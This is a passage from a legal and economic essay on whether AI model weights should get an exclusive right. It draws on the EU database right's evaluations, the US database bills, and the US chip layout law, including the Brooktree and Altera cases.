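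Supporters described the 1998 version as a misappropriation rule. Opponents, including directory publishers and associations of online banks and technology companies, replied that it was effectively a property right. They objected that it covered old information as well as time-sensitive news, and applied to third parties as well as competitors. They also objected that its test was whether copying harmed the owner's market, rather than whether copying destroyed the owner's incentive to collect the information. Supporters eventually conceded all three points. Their 2003 bill applied only if someone had copied time-sensitive information and such free riding would seriously threaten the database's existence or quality. One House committee approved it 16 to 7 in January 2004, but another backed a weaker bill that only a federal agency could enforce, and neither became law.

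The Commission's 2018 evaluation says the United States refused to adopt a database right because lawmakers feared creating an indirect property right in data and thought existing protection was sufficient. Politics also mattered. A congressional lawyer who had worked on the bills told Cardinale that Congress had debated the issue 11 times, and that it is much easier to stop a bill than to pass one.

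American database producers lacked this right, but they could rely on contracts, passwords, copyright in creative compilations and a limited rule against copying "hot news". A comparison between Europe and the United States therefore measures what an exclusive right adds to these other protections. The value of a right in weights would likewise depend on what it added to existing protection.

### The 2005 evaluation

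The Commission should have evaluated the right by the end of 2001, as IViR's *Database right case-law collection* notes, but published its first report in December 2005. The Commission sent a questionnaire to 500 European database producers and received 101 replies, two thirds of them from the UK. It also used the Gale Directory of Databases, the largest catalogue of the world's databases, to count those produced in Europe. Copyright Evidence's *Commission of the European Communities (2005a)*, which reproduces the report's main results, gives the counts for 1998, 2001 and 2004. The 2013 count comes from the second evaluation.

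| Year | European databases in the Gale Directory | Change since the previous row | The database right at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 3,092 | – | In force in the first countries, including the UK |
| 2001 | 4,085 | +32% | In force in all 15 member states |
| 2004 | 3,095 | −24% | Narrowed by the EU's highest court in November |
| 2013 | 4,684 | +51% | In force in its narrower form |

Europe had nearly the same number of databases in 2004 as in 1998. Its share of world production fell from 33 to 24 percent between 2002 and 2004, while the US share rose from 62 to 72 percent. The Commission concluded that the database right had "no proven impact" on the production of databases. Elsewhere it suggested that the right appeared to have reduced European production, a much stronger claim that the counts can't support.

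The producers were far more positive. Three quarters of respondents knew about the right, and 80 percent of those felt protected or well protected by it, according to IP Updates' *EU Database Protection Directive Under Review* (2005). Most respondents believed the right had helped Europe catch up with the US in investment, but did not think it had made European producers much more competitive globally. They also said it had increased legal certainty and lowered the cost of protecting their databases.

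James Boyle, a law professor and *Financial Times* columnist, ridiculed asking the holders of a monopoly whether they liked it. He compared the Directive to a drug that its manufacturer wanted to keep selling after the untreated patients in a trial had done better. Cardinale calls this overly simplistic, because the United States gaining ground after 2001 does not show that the right did harm.

### The trouble with counting databases

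Because makers don't register their databases, nobody knows how many the right protects or how much they cost to build. The Gale Directory counts finished databases rather than investment, and it counts a small database the same as a huge one. The Commission's contractor looked for better statistics for the 2018 evaluation and asked the industry to suggest some, without success.

The result also depends heavily on the year the count ends. If the Commission had reported on time, it might have used the 2001 figure and credited the right with an increase of about a third. An American industry representative drew a similar conclusion before the trend reversed, telling Congress in 2003 that the US share of database production had fallen from 69 to 60 percent since the EU adopted the Directive in 1996.

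Cardinale points out that Europe's decline in database production after 2001 coincided with the collapse of the dot-com boom, from which American producers may have recovered faster. He also notes that British output kept growing through 2003. The fall in the European total up to then must therefore have come from other countries, most of which had introduced this kind of protection more recently. This counts against the view that the right stimulates production, but two or three years around a stock market crash are too few to settle the question.

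The number of European databases rose sharply between 2004 and 2008, immediately after the court narrowed the right, but this is weak evidence that the original right had been holding producers back. The Commission associates the growth with publishers moving traditional databases online, and the American figures fit that explanation. There were about 3.0 US databases for every European one in 2004 and 3.1 in 2013, when the directory listed 14,604 American and 4,684 European databases. American production must therefore have grown about as fast as European production, even though no court had narrowed an American database right.

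The same comparison also counts against the right. Europe had it throughout these years and the United States did not, yet Europe did not catch up. A large and lasting benefit is hard to reconcile with that record unless something else was holding Europe back by about the same amount. A small effect could easily go undetected, because the European count rose by 32 percent and fell by 24 percent within six years, and swings of that size could hide a 5 percent increase or decrease in production caused by the right.

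A better test would compare countries that gained new protection, such as France, with the UK, where the right mostly replaced copyright, and would measure spending rather than count directory entries. Some of the data would be easier to collect for a right in model weights, because there are few frontier developers and outsiders can estimate how much computing power they use. But those developers sell their models worldwide and would respond to laws in several places at once, so it would be hard to find a comparison group that the right did not affect.

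### Investment decisions and the owners' case

For its second evaluation, published in 2018, the Commission asked database owners more directly about investment. It held a public consultation that drew 113 replies, and its contractor ran a separate online survey, interviewed experts and database makers, and held a workshop. In the online survey, most database owners said the Directive had not influenced their decisions to invest in collecting data, setting up a database or checking its contents. More than half of the makers also believed the right had not increased total investment in European databases or the number of databases produced.

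Responses to the public consultation were more favourable. Just over half of the owners who replied thought the right had encouraged investment in advanced data processing or stimulated the production of databases. Publishers, who have the most to gain, were especially enthusiastic. Both samples were small and self-selected, so neither figure reliably represents the industry. The online survey is still somewhat more persuasive, because it asked owners about their own decisions and owners have little reason to understate the benefits of a right they want to keep.

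Owners made a different argument for the right, that it helps them after someone has copied their data. A contract binds only the customer, while the right also applies to a stranger who scrapes the same data from a website. Fisher, Chicot and colleagues (2018), in the contractor's report, *Study in support of the evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC*, found that most makers at the workshop considered the right effective protection. About a third of the makers in the online survey reported high or moderate benefits from protection against third parties, and 42 percent from greater legal clarity. Few of them found the right expensive to use. Some commercial publishers preferred it to the patchwork of protections they had to assemble outside the EU.

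Publishers can value the right in this way and still invest the same amount. A publisher that expects a database to be profitable will build it with or without the right, but will be glad of the right if a rival later copies the contents. In the race formula, the right would raise V, the winner's reward, but too little to change most decisions. Similarly, experts whom the Commission consulted said that companies generally ignored the right when they wrote licences and turned to it mainly when a dispute reached court.

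The weak response had causes that might not apply to AI. Many database users had not heard of the right or did not understand it, which Fisher and colleagues argue made it a less reliable deterrent against copying. More than 60 percent of respondents to the public consultation found the idea of a substantial investment unclear. Frontier developers have large legal departments and would learn of a new right in weights immediately. They also spend far more on a single product than most database makers do, so a given percentage increase in expected revenue could justify a much larger investment. The European record is therefore a reason to doubt that a right in weights would greatly increase spending, but it does not rule it out.

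### Contracts and technical measures

The right's effect was small, most likely because makers already had other ways to protect their databases. In the public consultation, 72 percent of owners who answered relied on contracts always or in most cases, compared with 60 percent for copyright and 58 percent for the database right. A similar share often used technical protection such as paywalls. In the online survey, 24 respondents relied highly or moderately on technical measures such as passwords and encryption, compared with 18 for contracts and 17 for the database right.

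These differences are modest, and most owners combined several methods. Owners still used the right as an additional protection, though less than contracts. The Commission's report contradicts itself on whether publishers think contracts give them more legal certainty than the right does, so it is unclear which they would choose if they could have only one. The Commission nevertheless concluded that contracts and other protections could already provide enough incentive to produce databases.

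Contracts and technical measures are also incomplete substitutes for the database right. Contracts bind only the people who agree to them. Technical measures can keep others out, but EU law forbids bypassing them only if another right protects the contents. Without the database right, bypassing the technical protection on an uncreative database would sometimes be lawful. The American experience suggests that producers can manage despite these gaps, since database production in the United States has grown without an exclusive right, and contracts and technical protection are widespread.

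Alder, the imaginary AI developer, relies on the same two methods. If they prevent most copying of its weights file, a narrow right would probably increase its investment as little as the database right increased publishers' investment, unless Alder expected a leak.

The European evidence is less informative about a broad right. A database maker can often limit how many records each customer downloads without making its product useless, but Alder must give customers complete answers, which a rival like Cedar can train on. Contracts and technical measures may therefore protect less well against distillation than against database copying, so a right that covered distillation could affect investment more than the database right did.

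Removing or refusing an exclusive right can also leave users worse off. If the database right protects a database, a lawful user may re-use small parts of it even if the contract forbids it. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's highest court held that this guarantee does not apply to databases that neither copyright nor the database right protects, so their owners can impose any contractual restrictions that national law allows.

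A right in weights could likewise include exceptions, for example for safety research, that developers' terms of use could not override. Researchers might then be able to do work those terms now forbid. But the Directive's other exceptions show how easily an exception can fail to help users. Owners can generally exclude them by contract unless national law prevents it, and technical measures can make them hard to use. Only 18 percent of database users in the public consultation had relied on the exception for teaching and scientific research.

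### Competition and access

In 2018 the Commission found no significant case of companies using the right to lock up information that others needed, as critics had feared, and no evidence that the right seriously interfered with competition. Users who wanted access to a database worried more about its price and contract terms. In the online survey, 48 percent of users reported no additional costs from the right, 13 percent reported moderate costs and none reported high costs. The most common complaint was that licensing had become more complicated, because users sometimes needed permission under the database right as well as a contract.

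People who use data for research were less satisfied. Three quarters of academic respondents to the public consultation thought that the Directive failed to balance the interests of makers and users. Communia's *Database Directive Study* (2018) summarises similar criticism recorded in the supporting study, where many regarded the right as a barrier to innovation because owners could refuse to license data or make its re-use slower and more expensive. These opinions aren't a measure of how much research the right prevented.

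The clearest examples of blocked access involved public bodies. Practitioners told the Commission that authorities had used the right to prevent re-use of census data and official maps. In France, local authorities relied on it to keep genealogical records from a website until the highest administrative court ruled against them in 2017. These bodies collect such information as part of their public duties, so the right probably did little to encourage them to collect it. They received the right anyway, because the Directive automatically protects anyone who has invested enough, whether or not the investment needed encouragement.

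The right has also stopped at least one kind of follow-on innovation. In *Innoweb*, a company ran a website that let buyers search many used-car sites at once and linked to the advertisements it found. The EU's highest court decided in 2013 that this infringed the database right of one of those sites, because the service came close to being a parasitic competing product. The service was useful to buyers, but it depended on the sites that had collected the advertisements. Cedar's distilled model raises a similar conflict between the original producer and a cheaper or more convenient service built on its work.

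The Commission offers two explanations for the lack of wider harm. Contracts already determined most people's access to data, and the 2004 rulings had excluded many databases whose owner was the only possible source of the information. EBLIDA's *Response to the European Commission on the evaluation of EU rules* (2006), written on behalf of European libraries, gives a different explanation, that Europe had managed with the Directive's extraordinarily wide scope "by almost totally ignoring it". If many people copied without permission and few owners sued, the right could not have done much to harm competition or increase investment.

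The database right's mild effects on market power are therefore poor evidence that a broad right in weights would be harmless. A handful of developers with well-funded legal departments would be likely to enforce a broad right, and it would cover distillation, one of the main ways smaller companies catch up. A narrow right would not cover distillation, so the European experience is more relevant to it. Fisher and colleagues suggested that the EU reconsider the compulsory licences it had dropped before 1996, for cases in which a company controls the only source of some data. A legislature could attach the same condition to a right in weights, but it would have to decide what a fair price for a frontier model is.

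### Publication and secrecy

Unlike trade-secret protection, the database right continues after publication, so it could encourage makers to disclose their data. But it also protects unpublished databases, so a maker, unlike a patent applicant, doesn't have to disclose its work to get protection.

The evaluations contain little evidence that the right increased publication. About 30 percent of respondents to the public consultation thought it had improved access to data, and 33 percent thought it had improved re-use. Eighty-four percent of owners offered free and open access to at least some of their databases, but the right does not explain this, because organisations that want to share their data often waive the right through a standard open licence.

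There is a little evidence that weaker rights lead to more secrecy. After the 2004 rulings, the Commission predicted that makers who had lost protection would put more online databases behind access controls, and the 2018 survey found heavy use of them. But companies were moving their databases online in the same period, and online databases require passwords and payment systems anyway. Producers in the United States also rely heavily on technical protection, although they never had a database right to lose. The prediction may have been correct, but the growth of online services would have produced the same result.

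Fisher and colleagues proposed a way to get more disclosure in return for protection. The EU could shorten the term to five years and let makers renew it indefinitely if they registered the database and deposited a copy. Users would get access to old versions of databases that had once been public. People could also use the register to see which databases the right covered, and only makers who wanted the right enough to apply would have it.

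A similar bargain for model weights would be riskier. Researchers might gain access to older models that developers now withdraw without publishing, but the deposit would create another copy of each file that someone could steal. Opening the deposited files after five years would help historians and safety researchers somewhat, but it would do little for competitors if models became obsolete within months. A developer worried about misuse might not register at all. Disclosing training methods or test results would be less risky, but a legislature would have to require it explicitly.

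### Why the right survived

In 2005 the Commission set out four options: repeal the Directive, withdraw only the database right, amend that right, or change nothing. Cardinale notes that the Commission discussed withdrawal at the greatest length and listed only one disadvantage, resistance from European producers. The Commission described attachment to the right as "a political reality". It then asked for comments and received them from 55 contributors, 31 of them database producers. They favoured keeping the right in some form by 52 to 11, with some supporting more than one position. Support for keeping it was evenly split between amending it and leaving it alone, and those who wanted amendments disagreed about whether to make it stricter or looser. The Commission left the law as it was.

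The second evaluation ended the same way as the first. Fisher and colleagues advised the Commission not to overlook abolition, which they thought might not make the law any more uncertain. The Commission replied, in effect, that the right caused few problems, that businesses valued having the same rules throughout the EU, and that a limited reform would be disproportionate. The Commission still had no evidence that the right had achieved its main economic purpose.

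This standard is easier to meet than the economic test for a new right, which weighs extra investment against lost access. Kluwer Copyright Blog (2017) applied the lesson to a proposed right in industrial data, arguing that legislators should first demonstrate a real need through economic research. The same reasoning applies to weights. Once developers had a right in weights, they would probably defend it as publishers did, whether or not it had increased their investment. If the right had an expiry date, developers would at least have to persuade the legislature to renew it. A registration requirement would provide some of the data that the Commission never had.

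## Whether the EU database right already covers model weights

The EU database right probably doesn't cover model weights. If it did, European developers would already have an investment-based right in them and need no new law. A database must consist of independent items that people can retrieve one at a time, and its maker must have invested in collecting, checking or presenting those items. Money spent on creating them doesn't count. Weights probably fail both requirements, the second more clearly, though lawyers have to argue by analogy because the leading rulings concern football fixtures, horse races and maps.

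The legal scholar Sousa e Silva makes the main argument for protection in a 2024 post on the Kluwer Copyright Blog. White (2025) argues against protection in detail in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, a doctoral thesis at Bournemouth University.

### Is a single weight an independent item?

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, defined "independent" in *Fixtures Marketing v OPAP* (2004). A company that licensed the English and Scottish football fixture lists had sued OPAP, Greece's betting monopoly, for using them. The court held that items are independent if people can separate them without affecting their "informative, literary, artistic, musical or other value". There must also be some way to retrieve each item. The fixture list met both conditions. The date, time and teams of one match are useful to a bettor, even though the interest of a league lies in its overall result.

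Anyone with the file for Alder's model can find a single weight by its position, for example the number −0.0137 at row 311, column 4,096 of an array in the twentieth layer. Sousa e Silva points out that such values are easy to locate, but accepts that they are meaningless to a human reader. Being able to look up each number is not enough for the database right to apply. Software can also retrieve the numbers in a digital music recording one by one, but the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (1996) excludes a recording of a musical work as such.

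Sousa e Silva relies on a later ruling, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Freistaat Bayern v Verlag Esterbauer* (2015). An Austrian publisher had scanned topographic maps published by the German state of Bavaria to make its own maps for cyclists and skaters. The publisher and the European Commission observed that a point on a map consists of coordinates and a code for a feature such as a church. They said that a point loses almost all its value once removed from the map, because nobody can tell which town the church is in. The court replied that an item may lose value on removal as long as it still informs somebody on its own. It added that several pieces of information can together form one item, and that what matters is the item's value to anyone interested in it, not to a typical map reader. Sousa e Silva infers that weights form a database if some people see value in them.

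This inference is the weakest part of his argument about independence. People value the whole file, but the court asked about the value of what someone takes out of it. A surveyor can still learn where a church stands from its coordinates alone, but nobody can learn anything from a single weight of −0.0137, because its effect depends on the weights around it. In many networks, a programmer could double that weight and every other weight leading into the same unit, then halve every weight leading out of it, without changing any of the model's answers.

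A larger piece of the model is more likely to qualify. White notes that developers often export trained weights as the starting point for another model, a practice called transfer learning. The early layers of an image model might be valuable to a third party in this way, and the words "or other value" could cover usefulness as well as information. But the 2015 ruling required an item to keep its informative value, and a layer provides no information until someone builds the rest of a network around it.

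Some of White's arguments are weak too. He cites the legal scholar Josef Drexl's observation that a model is useless without its weights. That shows that the software depends on the weights, but it doesn't show that the weights have no value without the software. White also argues that EU lawmakers wanted to encourage databases that people consult, whereas developers usually hide their weights. But the Directive's 15-year term starts when the maker completes a database, even if the maker never publishes it, and open-weight developers do publish their weights. White's argument that a single parameter means nothing in isolation is stronger.

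### Does training collect the weights or create them?

A genuine database still gets no protection if its maker spent the money on creating its contents. The Court of Justice of the European Communities established this in four judgments on 9 November 2004, which it summarised in *Press Release Nº 89/04* (2004). In the best known, *British Horseracing Board v William Hill*, the body that organises British racing sued a bookmaker for publishing information about races and runners online. Maintaining the racing body's database cost about £4 million a year and involved around 80 employees, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

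The court counted only the work of seeking out, collecting, checking and presenting existing material. The Board was creating information when it decided where and when a race would take place and which horses would run, so this work didn't count. Checking a horse's details before adding it to the list was part of the same process and didn't count either. The football leagues lost for a similar reason, since they did not have to search for fixtures they had arranged themselves. The court explained in *OPAP* that the right is meant to encourage systems that store and process existing information, not the production of new information to put in them.

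Training calculates the values of Alder's weights, which looks like creation. Sousa e Silva concedes that this requirement is hard to satisfy but suggests several ways it might be met. The weights might represent information that already existed in the training data. Or, since weights are just numbers, they might have always existed, with training only collecting and organising them. He also cites the legal scholar Matthias Leistner's view that structuring raw data can count as an investment in presentation.

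Accepting the argument that numbers already exist would extend the database right to almost anything. "3 pm on Saturday" also existed before a league chose it for a match, and the court still treated the choice as creation. The argument about presentation is only slightly better. The court defined presentation as arranging the items in a database and making each of them accessible. The file format does this for weights at almost no cost, while the expensive part of training is finding the values.

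*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) offers better support for the idea that weights represent existing information. They argue that training compresses the training data into the weights. They tested Meta's Llama 3 on the linguist Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 0.2, compared with 0.003 for "red" or "blue". It gave each of the remaining words a probability above 0.9, so it had evidently memorised the sentence. They conclude that the database right can arguably protect weights.

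Llama 3's weights cannot hold most of its training text word for word, because by the paper's figures the text would take up about 230 times as many bits as the weights. Training therefore looks less like collecting than it would if the weights were a compressed archive. Memorising some sentences also doesn't make the weights themselves existing material, because Alder produced values such as −0.0137 through training and didn't copy them from a document.

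The English Court of Appeal has rejected a similar argument. After losing in 2004, the Board claimed that it had been gathering existing data, because the owners already intended to run their horses. 5RB's *British Horse Racing Board v William Hill Organization Ltd* explains that the court disagreed because only the Board could provide the official list of runners, and its approval made the list new material. If turning owners' entries into an official list creates something new, it is hard to see how turning trillions of words into billions of weights does not.

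The archive argument is also risky for developers. If training collects material from other people's databases, it might infringe their rights. EU law has exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data, and *Who Owns the Output?* (2025) explains that these extend to training general-purpose AI models. But Franceschelli and colleagues note that the exceptions mention only extraction and reproduction. A developer that published weights containing a substantial part of someone else's database might therefore still need permission. This risk is real for copyright, since the Munich court ruled that song lyrics memorised in a model's parameters are reproductions.

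The case against protection is less convincing for an older kind of model, the support vector machine, which keeps some of its training examples and uses them to draw a boundary between categories. The legal scholar Jean-Marc Deltorn suggests that these examples may qualify for protection. White replies that a single example is only a point in a mathematical space. But a point that consists of a patient's test results could still inform a doctor, and the developer collected it rather than calculating it. This argument doesn't help frontier developers, because the weights of a neural network are not training examples.

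A curated training dataset qualifies much more easily than weights do. Each document or labelled image is informative on its own, and the cost of finding and cleaning existing material counts as investment. White cites a 2020 survey in which data scientists spent 45 percent of their time loading and cleaning data and 11 percent training models. But the right gives limited protection against scraping, because a commercial developer may extract data it can lawfully access unless the owner has expressly reserved its rights. Boiko (2026), in *Legality and Challenges of Web Scraping Databases in the European Union*, says that developers regularly use databases for training with little or no payment to their owners.

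### What would follow if weights qualified

If a court nevertheless accepted weights as a protected database, and Alder were a European company, Alder could sue Birch for copying the leaked file. Alder would not have to show that the weights were still secret. Birch's online service might not be a separate infringement, because its customers receive answers rather than weights, but Birch could not run the service without first copying the file.

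A retraining run that cost millions would probably also start a new 15-year term, though Alder would have to prove that the investment was substantial. Sousa e Silva says it would be tricky to decide whether a retrained model was still the same database. Renewal would make little difference to the AI race, because frontier models become obsolete long before 15 years have passed. It would matter more if a legislature copied the rule into a new right that lasted only two or three years.

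The right would affect companies that fine-tune other developers' models sooner. Sousa e Silva argues that a fine-tuned version still uses a substantial part of the original, so anyone who published it would need the first developer's permission. A company might avoid this by publishing only the differences between the old and new weights, which users could add to copies they already have. Even a small investment in fine-tuning might give a company a separate right, so a model that several companies had adapted in turn could have several owners, any of whom might refuse permission. This would raise the cost of research that builds on open-weight models.

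The database right would make open-weight licences easier to enforce. Suppose Alder publishes its weights but forbids commercial use. A researcher accepts the licence and later reposts the file without it, and Birch downloads that copy. Birch has no contract with Alder, but it would infringe the right. In the United States, where Henderson and Lemley think weights are probably unprotectable, Alder would have a much weaker claim against Birch. Better enforcement might make Alder more willing to publish its weights, but not if it feared that people would misuse the model or that rivals would learn by studying it.

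Existing licences could become less certain. Apache 2.0, a common licence for open-weight models, grants permission under copyright and patents but does not mention database rights. Version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences does cover them. A court would probably infer that a developer who chose Apache 2.0 meant to allow use of the weights, but a cautious company might want explicit permission.

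Most frontier developers would not qualify for the right. The Directive protects EU citizens and residents, and companies formed under a member state's law with their headquarters, main place of business or registered office in the EU. A company with only a registered office there must also have a continuing link with a member state's economy. The French developer Mistral would qualify, but American and Chinese companies would not. An American company might try to assign its weights to a European subsidiary, since the Directive refers to "makers or rightholders". But the maker is whoever takes the initiative and the financial risk, which would be the American company, so there would probably be no right to assign.

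European developers could therefore sue American copyists in Europe, but an American developer whose weights leaked would have no database claim against a European copyist. The database right would hardly change what the companies now leading the race gain from finishing first.

### Would distillation count as extraction?

Even if the right covered weights, it would probably not cover distillation. Extraction means transferring all or a substantial part of a database's contents to another medium. Alder's file contains numbers, but Cedar receives only text. Cedar's finished model will have different weights, and perhaps a very different number of them.

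The ban on repeatedly and systematically taking small parts would not help Alder much either. In the horse racing case, the Court of Justice of the European Communities limited this rule to takings that could eventually rebuild the whole database or a substantial part of it. William Hill took information for every race and still could not have rebuilt the Board's database. Cedar could likewise collect ordinary answers for years without obtaining Alder's weights.

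Alder might point to *Innoweb*, the ruling against a website that searched other sites' used-car advertisements. But that website gave users access to the advertisements themselves, whereas Cedar's customers get no access to Alder's weights. Alder could reply that the real contents of its database are the knowledge encoded in the weights, some of which its model's answers contain. That argument would conflict with the Directive's preamble, which does not extend the right to facts or data themselves. Alder would also struggle to claim a database right in the answers, since its model creates them.

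Unlike ordinary distillation, an attack that used a model's answers to calculate its actual weights might well count as extraction. Alder would have to rely on its terms of use against ordinary distillation. The database right would therefore fall between a narrow right and a broad one, because it could cover fine-tuned versions but not distilled models.

### The abandoned data producer's right and the Data Act

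The EU has considered a new property right in data and decided against it. In January 2017 the European Commission proposed for discussion a "data producer's right" in the non-personal data that machines generate, such as readings from cars and factory equipment. The database right suits this data poorly, because it is debatable whether a sensor collects its readings or creates them. The new right would have gone to the owner or long-term user of the machine. The strong version was a property right enforceable against everyone, while a weaker one would have given the holder only a claim against people who misappropriated the data. The Commission dropped the idea in 2018, after its consultation found little support for a new kind of data ownership.

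The EU then widened access to machine-generated data through the Data Act of 2023, which began to apply in September 2025. The Act lets users of connected devices obtain the data those devices generate and share it with other companies. It excludes data obtained from or generated by such devices from the database right, so that manufacturers cannot use the right to refuse access. The European Commission's *EU copyright law* page also describes a review of the Database Directive that would focus on making machine-generated data easier to share and trade.

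The Data Act's rule does not settle whether the database right covers weights. A language model trained on web pages contains no data from a connected device. A carmaker's self-driving model is a closer case because it is trained on sensor readings, but its weights are not themselves readings. The Act is better evidence of what EU legislators want, because when companies held valuable data that others needed, legislators gave users access to it and limited an existing exclusive right.

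More recent proposals in the European Parliament concern the people whose work developers use. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a report that the Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs adopted. The committee wants developers to publish itemised lists of the copyrighted works they train on. It also wants EU copyright law to apply to every general-purpose AI system on the EU market, wherever it was trained. These measures would give authors more control over training but would not give developers any right in the resulting weights.

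## The right in semiconductor chip layouts

The United States has already created a right in computer chip layouts much like the one Alder might want. Manufacturers build a chip in layers, using stencils called masks to print each layer's pattern of components and connections onto silicon. In the early 1980s, a new layout could take years to design, but anyone who bought the chip could see the layout under a microscope. According to the House Judiciary Committee's report, *Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984* (1984), a new chip could cost as much as $100 million to develop, while a competitor could photograph its layers and copy the layout within several months for less than $50,000.

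Patents could cover a new circuit, but the expensive work was often arranging known circuits, which was rarely inventive enough to patent. Copyright did not cover useful articles such as chips. Some early bills would have extended it to chip layouts, but a congressional committee thought this would muddle copyright law. Congress instead passed the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984, which created a separate (sui generis) right for chip layouts. Patents and copyright probably leave model weights unprotected too.

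### What the Act protects and permits

The owner of a layout controls who may copy it and who may import or distribute chips that contain it. Under the statute, reprinted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Protection of Semiconductor Chip Products*, protection lasts ten years from registration or first commercial sale, whichever comes first. An owner who doesn't apply to register within two years of the first sale loses the right.

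Applicants must also deposit material that identifies the layout, and the Copyright Office decides what to accept. For weights, the office could accept a hash, a short code computed from the file, which would identify the registered model without revealing it. This would avoid creating another copy that could be stolen, but researchers would learn nothing from the hash.

A layout must be original and not commonplace in the industry to qualify for the right, so spending money on it is not enough. The standard is low, but a developer whose weights come from an automated process could still have trouble meeting it. A similar right for model weights would have to drop the originality requirement or accept the developer's choice of data and training method as satisfying it.

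The main limit on the right is an exception for reverse engineering. A competitor may copy an entire layout to study it, and may use what it learns in its own chip if the new layout is original. Plant variety law gives breeders a comparable freedom. Chip companies routinely studied each other's products, and at a 1979 hearing a representative of the chip maker Fairchild worried that a new right would leave them unsure what they could do with the results.

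Congress expected a company's paperwork to show whether it had studied a chip or pirated it. An Intel executive told the Senate that a genuine reverse engineer would have circuit diagrams, trial layouts, computer simulations and records of thousands of hours of work, while a pirate would have none of these.

### *Brooktree*: expensive research does not excuse copying

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) lost the first major case even though it had the paperwork. Brooktree, a small San Diego company, made a chip that produced the colours on computer screens. The chip's basic memory cell contained ten transistors, and more than 6,000 copies of that cell covered about 80 percent of the chip. AMD set out to make a competing chip in January 1986. Its engineer photographed Brooktree's chip, wrongly concluded that each cell had eight transistors, and spent about six months failing to make an eight-transistor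 design work.

Early in 1987, under pressure from his supervisors, he looked at Brooktree's chip again. He then adopted a ten-transistor design and solved the problem within a week. He testified that the idea had come from a job candidate, who had reportedly died by the time of the trial. He also admitted that he had never considered a different arrangement of the transistors, whereas Brooktree's engineer had tried about six.

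In *Brooktree Corporation v. Advanced Micro Devices, Inc* (1992), the Federal Circuit upheld a jury verdict against AMD, which had pointed to two and a half years of records and more than $3 million in spending. The jury could reasonably have decided that the records documented AMD's failures, and that AMD copied the cell as soon as it understood it. The court also rejected AMD's argument that only copying a whole chip counts as infringement. Copying an important part can be enough, even if it is a small share of the chip.

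### *Altera*: studying the whole layout, and using a product's output

Altera sold chips that customers could program with Altera's software. The software produced a file called a bitstream, which recorded the customer's design. A smaller company, Clear Logic, asked those customers to send it their bitstreams and used them to make cheaper chips that did the same job but could not be reprogrammed. Clear Logic's process took a few weeks, while the usual conversion took months. Altera sued over the layout of its chips and over its software licence, which allowed customers to use the software only to program Altera's products.

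Altera won on both claims and was awarded $30.6 million in damages. In *Altera Corp. v. Clear Logic, Inc.* (2005), the Ninth Circuit explained that a competitor may copy an entire layout to study it, including the protected parts. The competitor's resulting product may be substantially similar to the original, since the two often have to be interchangeable, but not substantially identical. The protected layout included the way Altera had grouped its transistors, which the court treated as a physical feature of the chip and not just an idea. One judge wrote separately to stress that the Act does not protect what a chip does.

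The licence claim is closer to distillation. Clear Logic had never agreed to Altera's terms, but the court held it liable for inducing customers to break them. It also held that federal copyright law did not override the claim, because Altera objected to the use of its software's output rather than to copying of the software. If Cedar paid Alder's customers to hand over their answers, knowing that Alder's terms forbade it, Alder might have a similar claim. The ruling would help much less against a company that collected answers customers had already posted online.

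### Study and copying in AI

Applied to Alder's weights, the line drawn in these cases would fall roughly as follows.

| Conduct | Likely result under a chip-style right |
|---|---|
| Researchers copy the file to examine how the model works | Permitted study |
| A rival studies the file, then trains its own weights from random starting values | Permitted, if the new weights are not a near copy |
| Birch sells access to the unchanged model | Copying |
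| A company fine-tunes the model lightly and sells the result | Probably copying |
| A rival keeps some of Alder's layers and trains the rest | Copying, if the layers it keeps are important |
| Cedar trains on Alder's answers | Outside the right, because Cedar takes no weights |

Fine-tuning is the hardest of these. It can slightly change every number in the file while leaving most of the model's abilities intact, much as AMD's cell differed from Brooktree's in minor details. A company might spend tens of millions of dollars on further training and document it thoroughly, but *Brooktree* suggests this would not excuse starting from Alder's file. A right modelled on chips could therefore restrict follow-on innovation more than a narrow right that treated every altered file as new. The developer of an open-weight model could avoid this by licensing fine-tuning, as many already do.

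Training logs would make a good paper trail, since they could show whether a run began from random numbers or from somebody else's weights. The weights would also be evidence. Two developers who train separately from random starting values will almost never arrive at the same numbers, so a close match would be hard to explain without copying. A copyist could hide the match by rescaling or reordering parts of the network without changing its answers, and a court would then need experts to reverse those changes.

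Distillation fits the words of the exception better than its purpose. Cedar ends up with its own weights that do a similar job, which is what the Act allows. But Congress assumed that a competitor would have to understand a chip and do substantial engineering. Cedar can collect answers automatically and may never learn how Alder's model works, so the exception would not give Alder the head start that slow reverse engineering gave chip makers.

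The exception also helped chip makers more than a similar one would help most AI developers. A chip's buyer can examine its layout, but selling access to a model does not reveal the weights. Freedom to study the weights would therefore help mainly with open-weight models, unless the legislature also required developers to give researchers access.

At least one proposal for AI borrows from the chip law, but it would protect a model's outputs, not its weights. In *Redesigning Copyright Protection in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Sun (2022) suggests a ten-year right in works that people make with AI's help, and no protection for works that AI makes on its own. The right could restrict some distillation if it covered the use of these works in training, but answers that Cedar obtained with automated questions would probably involve too little human contribution to qualify.

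### How much companies used the right

Chip makers readily registered their layouts at first. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Annual Report of the Register of Copyrights* (1986) records 916 registrations in the fiscal year that ended in September 1985. Some covered chips already on sale, which owners had to register by July 1985, but registrations stayed high after that deadline. The Office's corrected totals imply another 996 in 1986 and 963 in 1987. By fiscal year 2025 the number had fallen to seven, out of 415,780 registrations of all kinds, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

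Lawsuits under the Act were rare from the start. In 1988, Brooktree's lawyer believed the company's case was the first, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Brooktree Sues Industry Giant Over Proprietary Chip Design*. *A Bridge Between Copyright and Patent Law* (Hsieh, 2018) found only a handful of cases that involved or even mentioned the Act, and none applying it since *Altera*.

A law can deter copying without producing lawsuits, so these counts don't prove that the right was useless. The fall in registrations is stronger evidence, because a company can wait up to two years after launching a chip and register only if it sees a copy. Seven registrations a year therefore suggest that companies seldom see copies worth suing over. Registrations also stayed low after *Altera* showed how much a successful claim could be worth.

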